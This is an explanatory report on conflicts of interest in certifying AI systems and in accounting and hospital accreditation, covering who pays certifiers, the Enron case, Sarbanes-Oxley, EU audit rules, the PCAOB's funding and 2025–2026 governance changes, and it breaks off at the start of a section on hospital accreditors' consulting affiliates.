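# Independent certification of AI systems: conflicts of interest, and who pays the certifier

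## What certifiers do and how their independence can fail

Certification is a formal statement by a third party that a product, organisation or person meets a stated standard. People rely on it when they cannot check for themselves. A patient cannot inspect a hospital's infection records, for example, and a job applicant cannot examine the software that rejected their application. The certifier checks on their behalf, so a certificate is useful only if the certifier is competent and free to refuse certification.

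Licensing is the legal permission required to practise or operate. Certification is often voluntary, although the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) notes that it is a legal or contractual requirement in some industries. Accreditation is a formal finding that a body is competent and impartial. The term mostly applies to certifiers, but hospitals and law schools are also accredited. An audit is a structured examination of evidence against stated criteria that ends in a report or opinion. "Certifier" can cover any body that certifies, audits or evaluates so that others can rely on its findings. Its client is the party it examines, whether or not that party pays.

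Companies confuse certification with accreditation, which is a finding that an organisation is fit to certify others. Workday (2025), which sells personnel software, announced "certifications" in a headline and "accreditations" in the sentence below it. It had obtained a certificate for the way it manages AI and a second firm's opinion that it follows a US government framework for AI risk, but no accreditation.

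Who carries out an audit also matters. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audit systems in fields from nursing homes to children's toys. A company runs a first-party audit on its own products. A business partner, or someone the partner hires, runs a second-party audit, typically to check compliance with a contract. An ostensibly independent body runs a third-party audit. But if the client selects and pays that body, sets its scope and access, and has little obligation to act on the findings, the result may be "functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit". For AI, *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates outsiders whom the developer selects or pays from outsiders who are independent of it.

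### The chain behind a certificate

Suppose a vendor sells software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. Employers want some assurance before they buy, so the vendor seeks a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, records and controls an organisation uses to govern its AI. Workday holds such a certificate, and Eightfold AI's *Certified, recognized, trusted* announces one for a second company in the hiring business.

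Certification starts with a standard, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish, but they have no role after that. ISO does not certify anyone or let anyone use its logo in connection with certification. According to ISO's *How to become a certification body*, the public sometimes assumes that ISO does the certifying, because the certificate carries the name of an ISO standard.

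An accreditor, usually the national accreditation body, checks certifiers against ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2015), the general rulebook for those who certify management systems. ISO (2025) has added a supplement on the skills and procedures that AI requires. But accreditation is optional. ISO advises buyers to look for it but says that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. The vendor could therefore buy a certificate from a firm that no accreditor has examined, and to find out, an employer would have to look up the certificate, for instance in the online database CertSearch.

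The certifier, usually a private firm, reviews the vendor's application, plans the audit, gathers evidence and decides whether to issue a certificate in its own name. It returns for surveillance audits and later for recertification, so a new client brings in fees for more than one year. Its auditors see only a sample of the evidence, so ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2011), the previous edition of the rulebook, states in a note that no audit guarantees complete conformity.

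Employers and job applicants both rely on the result of a certification. Employers can at least ask the vendor questions, but applicants chose neither the vendor nor the certifier, and the certificate may not cover what they care about. National Law Review's *AI Employment Law* describes the lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a man who had sent more than 150 applications through Workday's website alleges that its AI discriminated against older applicants. In May 2025 the court conditionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, and less than a month later Workday announced its certificate. The certificate does not contradict the lawsuit, because it covers how the company manages AI rather than what happened to the people who applied.

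New York City has moved a little closer to licensing with Local Law 144, which forbids employers to screen candidates with an automated tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The audit must compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes and racial groups, and employers must publish a summary. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, shows that this is still far from a real licence: the department does not approve auditors, the vendor may commission the audit itself, and the law requires no particular action if the results are poor, although the ordinary ban on discrimination still applies.

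### Where bias comes from

GAO's *Independence*, part of the auditing standards of the US Government Accountability Office, lists seven categories of threat to an auditor's independence, which overlap in practice. GAO also asks for two kinds of independence. An auditor's judgement must be free of improper influence, and a reasonable and informed outsider must be able to believe that it is. A certifier can lose the second kind while keeping the first, in which case an honest vendor has paid for a certificate that nobody trusts.

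The most obvious problem is that the client pays the certifier and can leave. A contingent fee, one that depends on the result of the assessment, would give the certifier a direct incentive to pass everybody. A flat fee can have a similar effect more slowly, because a vendor that fails this year can take next year's fee to a rival. ISO accepts that payment by clients can threaten impartiality, and Accredia (2019), the Italian accreditor, is particularly concerned about certifiers with a single client or one dominant client. Competition can make the dependence worse. A certifier spends time in the first year learning how the vendor works, and if rivals push the opening fee below cost, it recovers the money only by keeping the client for several years. There is good evidence, including a randomised trial among environmental auditors, that who pays auditors changes what they report.

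A client that pays for an audit may also influence what it examines. Raji and colleagues describe two voluntary audits of hiring software. Pymetrics helped frame its auditors' questions, in what the auditors called a "cooperative audit". HireVue controlled the scope of its audit by the consulting firm ORCAA, publicized it through its own channels, and required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement to read the results. Even a scrupulous auditor could end up answering only the questions the client wanted answered.

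Certifiers may also sell advisory services (consulting, training or preparation work) to current or potential clients. These can easily bring in more than the certificate does, and the vendor can cancel them without giving a reason. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which pay consultants recommended higher salaries for chief executives when the consultants had other services to sell. They also cite research on takeovers in which the chance to sell other services made no difference to the quality of independent expert reports, so the effect does not appear everywhere.

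Some advice also creates a problem of self-review, where a certifier judges work that it did or advised on. If it wrote the vendor's procedures for testing the hiring system, any fault it finds in them is a fault in its own staff's work, even if it gave the advice for free. The boundary between auditing and consulting is not always clear. Under ISO's definition, a certifier is consulting if it prepares a client's manuals or gives it specific solutions, but not if it runs generic training or identifies "improvement opportunities". An auditor may therefore tell the vendor that its tests for age bias are weak, but explaining how this particular vendor should fix them is consulting. In Workday's announcement, a manager at the certifier, Schellman, calls his firm the company's "trusted partner in achieving" the certificate. That is an odd way for an examiner to describe itself, though nothing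 in the announcement suggests that Schellman gave advice.

Familiarity can weaken a certifier's independence even when no money is involved. Staff who visit the same vendor year after year come to like the people there and accept their explanations. Some will want to work there, and GAO treats job negotiations with a client as a threat to independence, along with long association, family ties and more than trivial gifts. Raji and colleagues report an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which monitors were more lenient towards places they had inspected before. But familiarity also brings expertise. A newcomer may need months to understand how the vendor's data fit together, and until then may miss problems that someone who knew the vendor would have spotted.

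Pressure can also come from a certifier's own colleagues. In some professions, the members run the body that licenses and disciplines them. If AI auditors had such a board, practising auditors would decide who may examine hiring systems and what counts as misconduct. They would understand the work better than most outsiders, but they would also benefit from keeping newcomers out, which keeps fees high, and from disciplining one another lightly. The result is usually called capture, which means that a certifier or regulator comes to serve those it oversees, or whoever controls its money, instead of the public.

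A public certifier doesn't risk losing clients, but a government sets its budget and often appoints its head. A state agency that certifies hiring systems might face pressure to approve one if the governor is trying to attract AI companies, or if the state uses the vendor's system to recruit its own staff. If the agency refused, it could lose funding or its director could lose their job. GAO lists outside interference in appointments and pay, and damaging restrictions on funds, as forms of undue influence. Its suggested safeguards include allowing only the legislature to remove an audit organization's head, and legally preventing the audited body from abolishing the organization.

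### A simple model of the certifier's choice

An illustration with invented numbers shows how payment, advice and enforcement interact. Suppose the vendor fails the standard and the certifier knows it. Passing the vendor anyway pays when

(F + A) × d × T > p × L

The left side is the income that a false pass saves on average, where F is the yearly certification fee, A is the yearly advisory income, d is the added chance of losing the client after a refusal, and T is the number of years at stake. The right side is the expected penalty, where p is the chance that the certifier gets caught and L is what it then loses.

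Suppose F is $100,000, d is 0.4, T is three years, p is 0.05 and L is $5 million. With no advisory work, the gain is $120,000 ($100,000 × 0.4 × 3) and the expected loss is $250,000 (0.05 × $5 million), so the certifier does better to refuse. The table varies these assumptions.

| Situation | Gain from a false pass | Expected loss | Better for the certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification fee only | $120,000 | $250,000 | Refuse |
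| Fee plus $300,000 a year for advice | $480,000 | $250,000 | Pass |
| Fee only, but p falls to 0.02 | $120,000 | $100,000 | Pass |
| Third party assigns the certifier, pooled fees, no advice | $0 | $250,000 | Refuse |
| Third party assigns the certifier, pooled fees, $300,000 of advice continues | $360,000 | $250,000 | Pass |

Granting an undeserved certificate becomes more profitable than refusing it once advisory income reaches about $108,000 a year, barely more than the certification fee. With $300,000 of advisory income, the chance of detection would have to reach 9.6 per cent for refusal to be more profitable, compared with 2.4 per cent for a certifier that sells no advice.

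Regulators may not reliably catch lenient auditors. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller found in December 2025 that the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 was "ineffective", with poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. The law places duties on employers, not on their auditors, but a city that struggles to check whether employers have complied is unlikely to notice when an auditor has been too lenient.

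If clients pay into a common fund and a third party picks the certifier, the vendor cannot punish a refusal by withdrawing the certification fee. In the formula, d falls to zero, and even a small risk of detection is enough to favour refusal. But if the certifier may still sell advice to the vendor, the vendor can punish a refusal by cancelling that contract, and the certifier's incentive to approve remains almost as strong, as the last row of the table shows.

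### What the model leaves out

The formula treats all income as profit, which exaggerates the temptation somewhat. Its larger omissions are honesty, reputation and unconscious bias.

Many certifiers would refuse to compromise their judgement, however much they stood to gain. Professional bodies and courts have worked from that assumption. According to *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants acknowledges the pressures on auditors but maintains that they can be independent enough for the public to rely on them. Warren Burger, then Chief Justice of the US Supreme Court, wrote in 1984 of "a public responsibility transcending any employment relationship with the client". His statement describes the duty well enough, but it is not evidence that auditors fulfil it.

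Certifiers have a selfish reason to be honest if dishonesty could damage their reputation. *The Market for Liars*, by McLennan and Park, presents a theoretical model in which auditors known for honesty can refuse bribes because they fear losing that reputation. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) offers some empirical support. It found that, among companies in possible financial distress, auditors were more likely to issue a warning about survival to larger clients, and that larger clients in general showed less sign of room to manipulate their earnings. The formula, with its fixed L, implies the opposite, that certifiers should be most lenient with their biggest clients. Presumably a scandal at a large client does more damage, so L grows along with F. It is doubtful that this would protect job applicants, because a hiring system that ranks older people a little lower does not embarrass its certifier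 in public the way a company's collapse after a clean audit embarrasses its auditor.

The formula also assumes that the certifier knows the client has failed, but often the evidence is ambiguous and the certifier only leans toward a conclusion. Smith School of Business' *Auditors dilemma* reports an experiment in which highly experienced auditors considered corrections to the accounts of a client in merger talks. In one version, the managers only asked the auditors to bear the talks in mind. In another, the managers explicitly asked them to waive further corrections and tied their continued engagement to the merger. The researchers concluded that client pressure affects even very experienced auditors. The milder version is more worrying for a certifier of hiring systems, because nobody requests anything improper and an auditor who gives way may believe he is being reasonable. Heavier penalties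 do little to prevent that kind of error, because they deter people who know they are cheating.

Reformers have tried several remedies. Bans on advice stop certifiers from selling advisory services to their clients. Cooling-off periods set a minimum time between advising or working for a client and certifying it, in either order. European Accreditation's *Question 33.1 Impartiality* discusses an ISO rule that recognises a two-year period. Rotation replaces the certifier or its senior staff at intervals. Under fee pooling, clients pay into a common fund that pays the certifiers, so no client pays its own. A levy funds an oversight body through a compulsory charge on an industry or profession. For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of public money and industry fees. Public registers list certifiers or certificates with their status, and sometimes their funding and any sanctions against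 them.

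## Accounting: separating audit from consulting, and funding the overseer by levy

A company that sells shares to the public must pay an outside firm to audit its accounts, and the investors who rely on the audit have little say in who carries it out. The United States has tried two of the remedies above for more than twenty years. It bars auditors from selling many kinds of advice to the companies they audit, and it funds an overseer of auditors through a levy on those companies. Accountants may also audit AI systems one day, and California's 2026 legislation on AI auditors makes exemptions for them.

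### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron, an energy trading company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. It had used partnerships run by its finance chief and his staff to hide debts and inflate profits. A month before filing, it cut almost $600 million from the profits it had reported since 1997. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, had approved Enron's accounts every year.

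In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, with $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including tax services and consulting. In the earlier formula, A was slightly larger than F. For part of the 1990s Andersen had also run Enron's internal audit, so it was partly checking its own work.

There are signs that the fees influenced Andersen. A committee of Enron's board, led by the law professor William Powers, reported in February 2002 that Andersen had billed $5.7 million for advice on two groups of the partnerships, on top of its regular audit fees. The committee concluded that Andersen had not fulfilled its professional responsibilities. A year earlier, Andersen partners had met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an internal email that later became public, they discussed whether the size of the fees might look like a threat to independence, remarked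 that the fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep the client. Carl Bass, an in-house expert at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. The month after the meeting, Andersen removed him from Enron matters because Enron had complained about him.

But none of this shows that consulting caused the failure. Without any consulting, Andersen would still have had $25 million a year in audit fees to lose. Enron's mix of fees was also unremarkable for the time. In April 2001 the Wall Street Journal surveyed 307 large companies and found that on average they paid their auditors nearly three times as much for other services as for the audit. At Enron the ratio was barely more than one to one. If consulting income were enough to corrupt an auditor, many of those companies should have been in worse trouble than Enron.

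The courts did not settle the question either, because the case against Andersen did not require them to decide why its audits were bad. In June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed Enron documents, and Andersen soon stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty.

Andersen's behaviour is easier to understand from the position of the partner in charge of the Enron account, whose career depended largely on that one client. Enron brought in well under 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of roughly $9 billion, yet the scandal destroyed the firm. A certifier's managers may truthfully say that no client is large enough to influence them, even though losing one client would ruin the person who signs the certificate.

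Andersen's earlier failure at Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company, has a similar mixture of causes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, found in 2001 that Andersen had billed the company's headquarters about $7.5 million for audits and $11.8 million for other work over seven years. It also found that, from when the company went public until 1997, all its chief financial officers and chief accounting officers had previously been Andersen auditors. Advisory income and familiarity were both present, and nobody can tell from one case how much each contributed.

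### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

In July 2002, before it was clear what had gone wrong, Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, which addresses several of the possible causes.

The Act makes it unlawful for an auditor to sell a public company any of eight kinds of service while auditing it:

- bookkeeping
- design of financial information systems
- appraisals and valuations
- actuarial work
- outsourced internal audit
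- management functions or human resources
- broking, investment advice or investment banking
- legal services and expert services unrelated to the audit

A new oversight board may add other bans, and may grant exemptions case by case. Several of the bans, such as those on bookkeeping and valuations, directly address the problem of auditors reviewing their own work.

Everything else, including tax advice, remains legal if the client's audit committee approves it in advance and the company discloses the approval to investors. An exception covers services that the company didn't recognise as non-audit work at the outset, if they total no more than 5 per cent of what it pays the auditor that year. For a client the size of Enron, the limit would have been $2.6 million.

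The audit committee is a group of the company's own directors. Under the Act, it hires the auditor, sets the fee, oversees the work and resolves disagreements between the auditor and the managers. Its members may not take consulting fees from the company or be affiliated with it in other ways. This moves these decisions away from the finance chief, whose work the auditor is checking, but the company still pays the auditor, and its directors may have their own reasons for wanting a favorable audit.

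The Act also forbids a firm to keep the same lead or reviewing partner on an audit for more than five years in a row. The firm can stay indefinitely, so it can still expect decades of fees from a company that it keeps happy. In the earlier model, partner rotation shortens T for the partner but not for the firm. Congress asked the Government Accountability Office to study compulsory rotation of firms, and in 2003 the office concluded that it might not be the most efficient way to strengthen independence, given the cost and the loss of knowledge about the client.

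Finally, there is a cooling-off period for moves to clients. A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive, controller, chief financial officer or chief accounting officer worked for the firm and took part in that company's audit during the year before the current audit began. The rule is narrow and does not cover moves to more junior jobs, or a partner who advised the company on tax but never worked on its audit. It would have made no difference at Enron, whose chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, had left Andersen about ten years earlier.

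Under the Act, Andersen could not have run Enron's internal audit, and the audit committee would have had to approve the tax work. It is less clear that the Act would have stopped the advice on the partnerships, because its list of prohibited services does not mention advice on how to account for a transaction, and auditors give some of that advice in the normal course of an audit. The Act also lets accounting firms run large consulting businesses, as long as they sell the prohibited services only to companies they do not audit. This can create a subtler temptation, because an audit client that needs a consultant can change auditors and become a consulting client of its former auditor.

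### The European cap

The European Union bans auditors from selling some services to their audit clients and limits their income from the rest. The rules, set out in Regulation 537/2014, have applied since June 2016 to auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers. Once an auditor has sold permitted non-audit services to such a client for three consecutive years, its income from them may not exceed 70 per cent of its average audit fee from that client over those years. Services required by law do not count towards the cap. If Enron's audit fee had averaged $25 million, the limit would have been $17.5 million, compared with the $27 million that Andersen earned from other work.

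A cap does not depend on an audit committee's judgement, and it prevents fees for advice from far exceeding the audit fee. But at the cap, advice still makes up about 41 per cent of the client's total payments (0.7 ÷ 1.7), so the firm still has a lot of income to lose. Because the cap is a percentage of the audit fee, a firm that wants to sell more advice also has a reason to charge more for the audit, although clients will presumably resist.

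The EU goes further than the United States on the audit fee itself. If one client supplies more than 15 per cent of an auditor's income for three years in a row, the auditor must tell the client's audit committee and discuss safeguards. The client must normally change its audit firm after ten years. Member states may extend this limit to 20 years if the client holds an open tender, or to 24 if it uses joint auditors.

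These rules haven't prevented failures. EY approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for about a decade before it collapsed in 2020 with €1.9 billion missing. Most of those audits predate the EU's rules, so the case is a poor test of them, but it shows that auditors can miss a very large fraud even when consulting isn't the cause.

### Does advice make audits worse?

In early 2001 an SEC rule began requiring American companies to publish what they paid their auditors for different services, and researchers soon began using the figures.

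*The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) examined 3,074 companies that disclosed their auditors' fees. Companies that spent a larger share of those fees on non-audit work tended to have larger discretionary accruals, which are the accounting entries that depend most on managers' judgement. They were also more likely to meet analysts' profit forecasts exactly or beat them narrowly. Both are common signs that managers have adjusted the profits, and both were less common among companies that paid higher audit fees.

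Auditors going easy on their best consulting clients could explain this result. But a company that is growing fast or buying other companies may need a lot of consulting and also have unusual accruals, even if its auditor is strict. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, studied fees from the same period using a measure of accruals that adjusts for company performance. They found no systematic evidence that auditors with more non-audit income let clients inflate their profits.

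*Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined "going concern" warnings, which an auditor must add to its opinion when it has substantial doubt that a company will survive the next year. The decision belongs to the auditor alone, and clients hate the warnings because they frighten lenders. Among 1,158 companies in financial distress, 96 received such a warning for the first time. Auditors with large non-audit fees were no less likely to give one, and neither audit fees nor total fees made a significant difference. The paper concluded that auditors' fear of lawsuits and of a damaged reputation outweighed the influence of the fees.

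With only 96 warnings, the study could have missed a modest effect. More importantly, failing to issue a warning is very embarrassing for an auditor if the client goes bankrupt three months later, whereas people may never notice that the auditor accepted an optimistic estimate of bad debts. Auditors could well stand up to clients over warnings but give in over estimates, in which case these results would not really contradict those of Frankel, Johnson and Nelson.

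Both early studies also measured fees that the client was already paying. These may be the wrong fees to measure, because an auditor has more to gain from leniency when the client still has services left to buy. Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014), in *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality*, therefore examined whether lenient audits came before an increase in advisory fees. They found signs of weaker audits before Sarbanes-Oxley among clients that had room to buy more services and later did so, but they did not find this pattern after the Act.

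This is perhaps the best evidence for the ban, and it would explain why studies of current fees found so little. But the Act introduced inspections of auditors at the same time as it restricted their services, and auditors had just seen Andersen collapse. Any of these could have made them stricter.

### What an auditor learns by advising

Accounting firms have long argued that advisory work makes them better auditors. A firm that prepares a company's tax return has to understand where the company earns its profits and which of its claims a tax inspector might challenge. The same knowledge helps an auditor judge whether the company has set aside enough money for tax. If two firms do the work, the client pays for each to learn this separately.

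Some evidence supports this, mainly for tax services. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) used unpublished fee data for 1995 to 2000 to compare companies that later had to correct their accounts with similar companies that did not. Companies that bought more tax services from their auditors were less likely to need a correction. Fees for designing financial systems and for internal audit, both of which Congress later banned auditors from providing to audit clients, had no significant link with corrections. Fees for other, unspecified services were associated with more corrections.

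In *Auditor-Provided Nonaudit Services and Audit Effectiveness and Efficiency*, Knechel and Sharma (2012) looked at speed instead. They found that before Sarbanes-Oxley, auditors with larger non-audit fees finished their reports sooner, without apparent harm to quality. That is consistent with the firms' argument, but an auditor who asked fewer questions would also finish sooner, so the result depends heavily on how well the study measured quality.

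The tax finding may partly reflect the kind of company that buys tax advice from its auditor. Well-run companies with simple affairs could buy it more often and make fewer mistakes. The advisers' knowledge helps the audit only if they talk to the auditors, and large firms sometimes restrict such talk to protect confidentiality or independence.

Researchers have generally found less harm from advisory work than the Enron scandal led people to expect, and the benefits are also modest. The bans on bookkeeping and similar work don't really need statistical support, since it is hard to see how a firm could credibly check books it had kept. Much of the case for the other bans rests on the appearance of independence. Frankel and his colleagues found that share prices fell when companies disclosed high non-audit fees, but the effect was small.

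### An overseer that auditors cannot starve

Before 2002 the American accounting profession largely supervised itself. Its Public Oversight Board had distinguished members and a small budget provided by the profession. In 2000 the SEC asked the board for special reviews of whether the large firms were obeying independence rules, but the professional section that funded the board said it would not pay for them. The board voted to dissolve itself in January 2002.

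Sarbanes-Oxley replaced the audit profession's self-regulation with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers the firms that audit public companies, writes auditing standards, inspects audits and punishes violations. The PCAOB is legally a nonprofit corporation, not a government agency. It has five full-time members, of whom exactly two must be or have been certified public accountants. Members may not take money from accounting firms, except for fixed retirement payments.

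Most of its money comes from a levy, officially the "accounting support fee". Accounting firms pay registration and annual fees, which the board deducts from the amount it has to raise. The companies whose accounts they audit pay nearly all the rest, in proportion to their market value:

company's share = amount to be raised × company's market value ÷ total market value of all paying companies

The market value is a monthly average over the previous year. According to the PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies with an average value of $75 million or less generally pay nothing, and neither do investment funds worth $500 million or less. Larger funds count at a tenth of their value. The table divides a hypothetical $1 million levy among four payers.

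| Payer | Market value | Value counted | Share of the levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | $6 billion | $6 billion | $600,000 |
| Company B | $3 billion | $3 billion | $300,000 |
| Investment fund C | $10 billion | $1 billion | $100,000 |
| Company D | $50 million | $0 | $0 |

If Company A doubles in value and the others stay the same, its bill rises to $750,000 and B's and C's bills fall, but the board still collects $1 million. The board's income therefore does not depend on the stock market or on any particular company's approval. Large companies pay most of the levy. When the first bills went out, Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes Oxley hit* reported that the top 1,000 companies would pay 87 per cent of the total and that just under two-thirds of payers would owe $1,000 or less.

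A company that refuses to pay the levy is charged 6 per cent interest. Auditors also help to collect the levy, which funds their own inspector. With minor exceptions, they may not sign a clean opinion on a company's accounts while its bill is overdue, and a public company can hardly do without one.

The Act removes another source of bias by sending the fines that the board collects to a scholarship fund for accounting students, once Congress has authorised the spending. The board therefore has no financial reason to fine a firm when money is short, or to treat firms leniently to keep them in business. The Act also exempts the board from the annual process by which Congress funds federal agencies.

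The levy pays for the inspector, but each company still pays its own auditor. Fee pooling would change that too. The levy can raise p, the chance that somebody catches a lenient auditor. In 2024 PCAOB inspectors found that in 39 per cent of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors pick risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but without the inspections investors would have known nothing about these failures.

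Inspection also seems to change auditors' behaviour. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with auditors in countries whose governments long refused to allow inspections. Those open to inspection issued more going concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, but the finding fits the theory well.

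### Who controls the overseer

The levy protects the PCAOB from auditors and their clients but offers much less protection from the government. The SEC appoints the board's members and must approve its budget, levy and rules. It can also reduce or cancel the penalties the board imposes on firms.

PCAOB members served five-year terms, and Congress originally let the SEC remove them only after a hearing and for serious faults such as wilful abuse of authority. That protection lasted until 2010. The board had inspected Beckstead and Watts, a small accounting firm in Nevada, criticised its audits and opened an investigation. The firm and an advocacy group, the Free Enterprise Fund, sued, arguing that the board was unconstitutional.

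In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*, the Supreme Court agreed in part with the board's challengers, by five votes to four. The Court assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for good cause. The commissioners in turn needed good cause to remove board members, so the president had no effective way to hold the board to account. The Court held that these two layers of protection together were unconstitutional. It struck down the board members' protection and left the rest of the Act standing. The board survived, but the SEC has since been able to dismiss its members at will.

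The SEC has used this control under administrations of both parties. It replaced the entire board in 2017, when former PCAOB employees were involved in a scandal over leaked inspection plans at KPMG. In 2021, under a chairman appointed by President Biden, it removed the board's chairman, William Duhnke, and invited candidates for every seat.

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to abolish the PCAOB. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have moved the board's duties into the SEC. The Senate planned to pass the bill under a procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes measures whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. In June the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the PCAOB provision did not qualify, and it was dropped from the bill. A future Congress could still abolish the board by ordinary legislation.

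Supporters of lighter regulation could take the next steps without Congress. Erica Williams, who had chaired the PCAOB since January 2022, left in July 2025, reportedly at the request of the new SEC chairman, Paul Atkins. According to Soyoung Ho (2025), in *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*, Atkins announced that same month that he expected the SEC to consider board members' pay when it reviewed the PCAOB's budget. As a commissioner in 2007, he had objected to board members' salaries.

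What followed shows how much influence the SEC has through its power to approve the board's budget. In October the board proposed cutting its members' salaries by 20 per cent, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026). The SEC responded formally to the draft on 26 November with a "passback" letter, according to its *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026). On 19 December the board voted unanimously for a budget that cut the chair's pay by 52 per cent and other members' pay by 42 per cent, and the SEC approved it in January.

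| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $399.7 million | $362.1 million |
| Levy | $374.9 million | $306.0 million |
| Chair's salary | $672,676 | about $323,000 |
| Other members' salaries | $546,891 | about $317,000 |
| Staff at year end | 864 | 817 (planned) |

There is a reasonable case for the cuts. Christina Ho, a departing board member, pointed out that the budget had grown by about 40 per cent between 2022 and 2025, and that the board had underspent it by an average of more than 7 per cent a year since 2018. She wanted a deeper cut. The PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget* puts the reduction at only 3.7 per cent of expected 2025 spending. Kara Stein, another departing member, replied that the Act allows pay comparable to the private sector because the board has to regulate a complex profession. The staff matter more here than the five board members, since an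 inspector who can't follow a large firm's audit won't find much wrong with it. Among staff, the 2026 budget cut salaries only for the most highly paid.

Atkins presented the budget as a way to control the board as well as to save money. In the SEC (2026) announcement, he said the levy "functions as a tax on public companies and broker-dealers" and called the SEC's supervision a check on the board's authority over audit firms and on "potentially excessive burdens". An appointed regulator can legitimately answer to an elected government, and someone has to stop a body with a guaranteed income from growing without limit. But a government that wants auditors to face less scrutiny can use the same power, and outsiders will struggle to tell which purpose it is serving.

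The levy does not fully shield the board from general budget cuts. The Act states that the levy is not public money, but the president's budget office has decided that the automatic federal spending cuts known as sequestration apply to it. For 2026 the board had to hold back 5.7 per cent of its budget, or $20.6 million, although it could spend the $22.8 million it had held back the year before.

On 30 January 2026, after the new budget, the SEC (2026) named Demetrios Logothetis chairman of the PCAOB and appointed three other members. Only George Botic, the acting chairman, remained from the old board. Logothetis spent forty years at EY, one of the largest firms that the PCAOB inspects. He retired in 2019, so he meets the Act's requirement that an accountant who chairs the board must have been out of practice for at least five years. He presumably knows better than most candidates how large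 audits go wrong, but he may also see inspections from an audit partner's point of view. Another appointee, Mark Calabria, came from the White House budget office. The third, Kyle Hauptman, who chaired the federal regulator of credit unions, was not sworn in until August, at the SEC (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB swears in board member Kyle Hauptman*).

The new board has begun to reconsider how it supervises firms. It plans to rethink inspections and to ask which parts of a delayed standard on firms' quality controls are unnecessary (Mondaq, *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*, 2026). In August it was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026). On 10 November it divided its enforcement staff into five specialised units (Ceresney, June and Flinn, *What PCAOB Division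 Reorganization Means For Enforcement*, 2026). One unit deals with the global networks to which the largest firms belong, so not all the changes point towards weaker enforcement.

Later that month the board adopted a strategy for 2026 to 2030 and a 2027 budget of $350 million, about 12 per cent below the 2025 budget. The 2027 budget still needed the SEC's approval when Umesh (2026) reported it in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*. Under the strategy, enforcement will concentrate on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. This may be a sensible use of fewer staff, but it will do less to deter auditors from approving doubtful accounts at companies that have not yet collapsed.

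## Medicine: hospital accreditors that sell advice, and certificates for clinical AI

American hospitals choose and pay the private bodies that inspect them, much as companies choose and pay their auditors. Some of these inspectors also sell hospitals advice on how to pass. In 2002, Congress barred auditors from selling many services to the companies they audit, but the first general federal limits on hospital inspectors' advice don't take effect until June 2027.

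State medical boards license doctors, and licence fees pay for most of the boards' work. Specialty boards, which are private nonprofits, certify doctors in fields such as cardiology, and doctors pay for the certificate through exam and annual fees. Many hospitals and insurers require this certificate, though the law does not. Private accreditors inspect hospitals, and the hospitals pay for the inspections.

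### How a private inspection counts for Medicare

Associations of doctors and hospitals founded the Joint Commission, the largest hospital accreditor, as a nonprofit in 1951. Its power comes from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and some disabled people. To receive Medicare payments, a hospital must show that it meets federal health and safety conditions. A state agency can inspect it at public expense, or it can pay an accreditor whose programme has been approved by the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare. If the hospital passes the accreditor's inspection, CMS "deems" it to have met the conditions. Nine accreditors have this authority, according to a CMS memo (2026).

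CMS approves an accreditor for up to six years after reviewing its standards, its inspectors' training and its finances. The accreditor then inspects each hospital without notice at least every 36 months. GAO's *Hospital Accreditation* (2006) reports that more than 80 per cent of hospitals used the Joint Commission to satisfy most of Medicare's conditions in 2003. The Senate Finance Committee (2006) noted that the Joint Commission then had a statutory authority that no other healthcare accreditor shared. Congress ended this privilege in 2008, and the Joint Commission now applies to CMS for approval as its rivals do.

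Accreditation is formally voluntary, but few hospitals could manage without Medicare, so an accreditor that refuses a hospital threatens much of its income. A hospital that dislikes its accreditor can switch to another or ask for a state inspection instead.

### The consulting affiliate and its firewall

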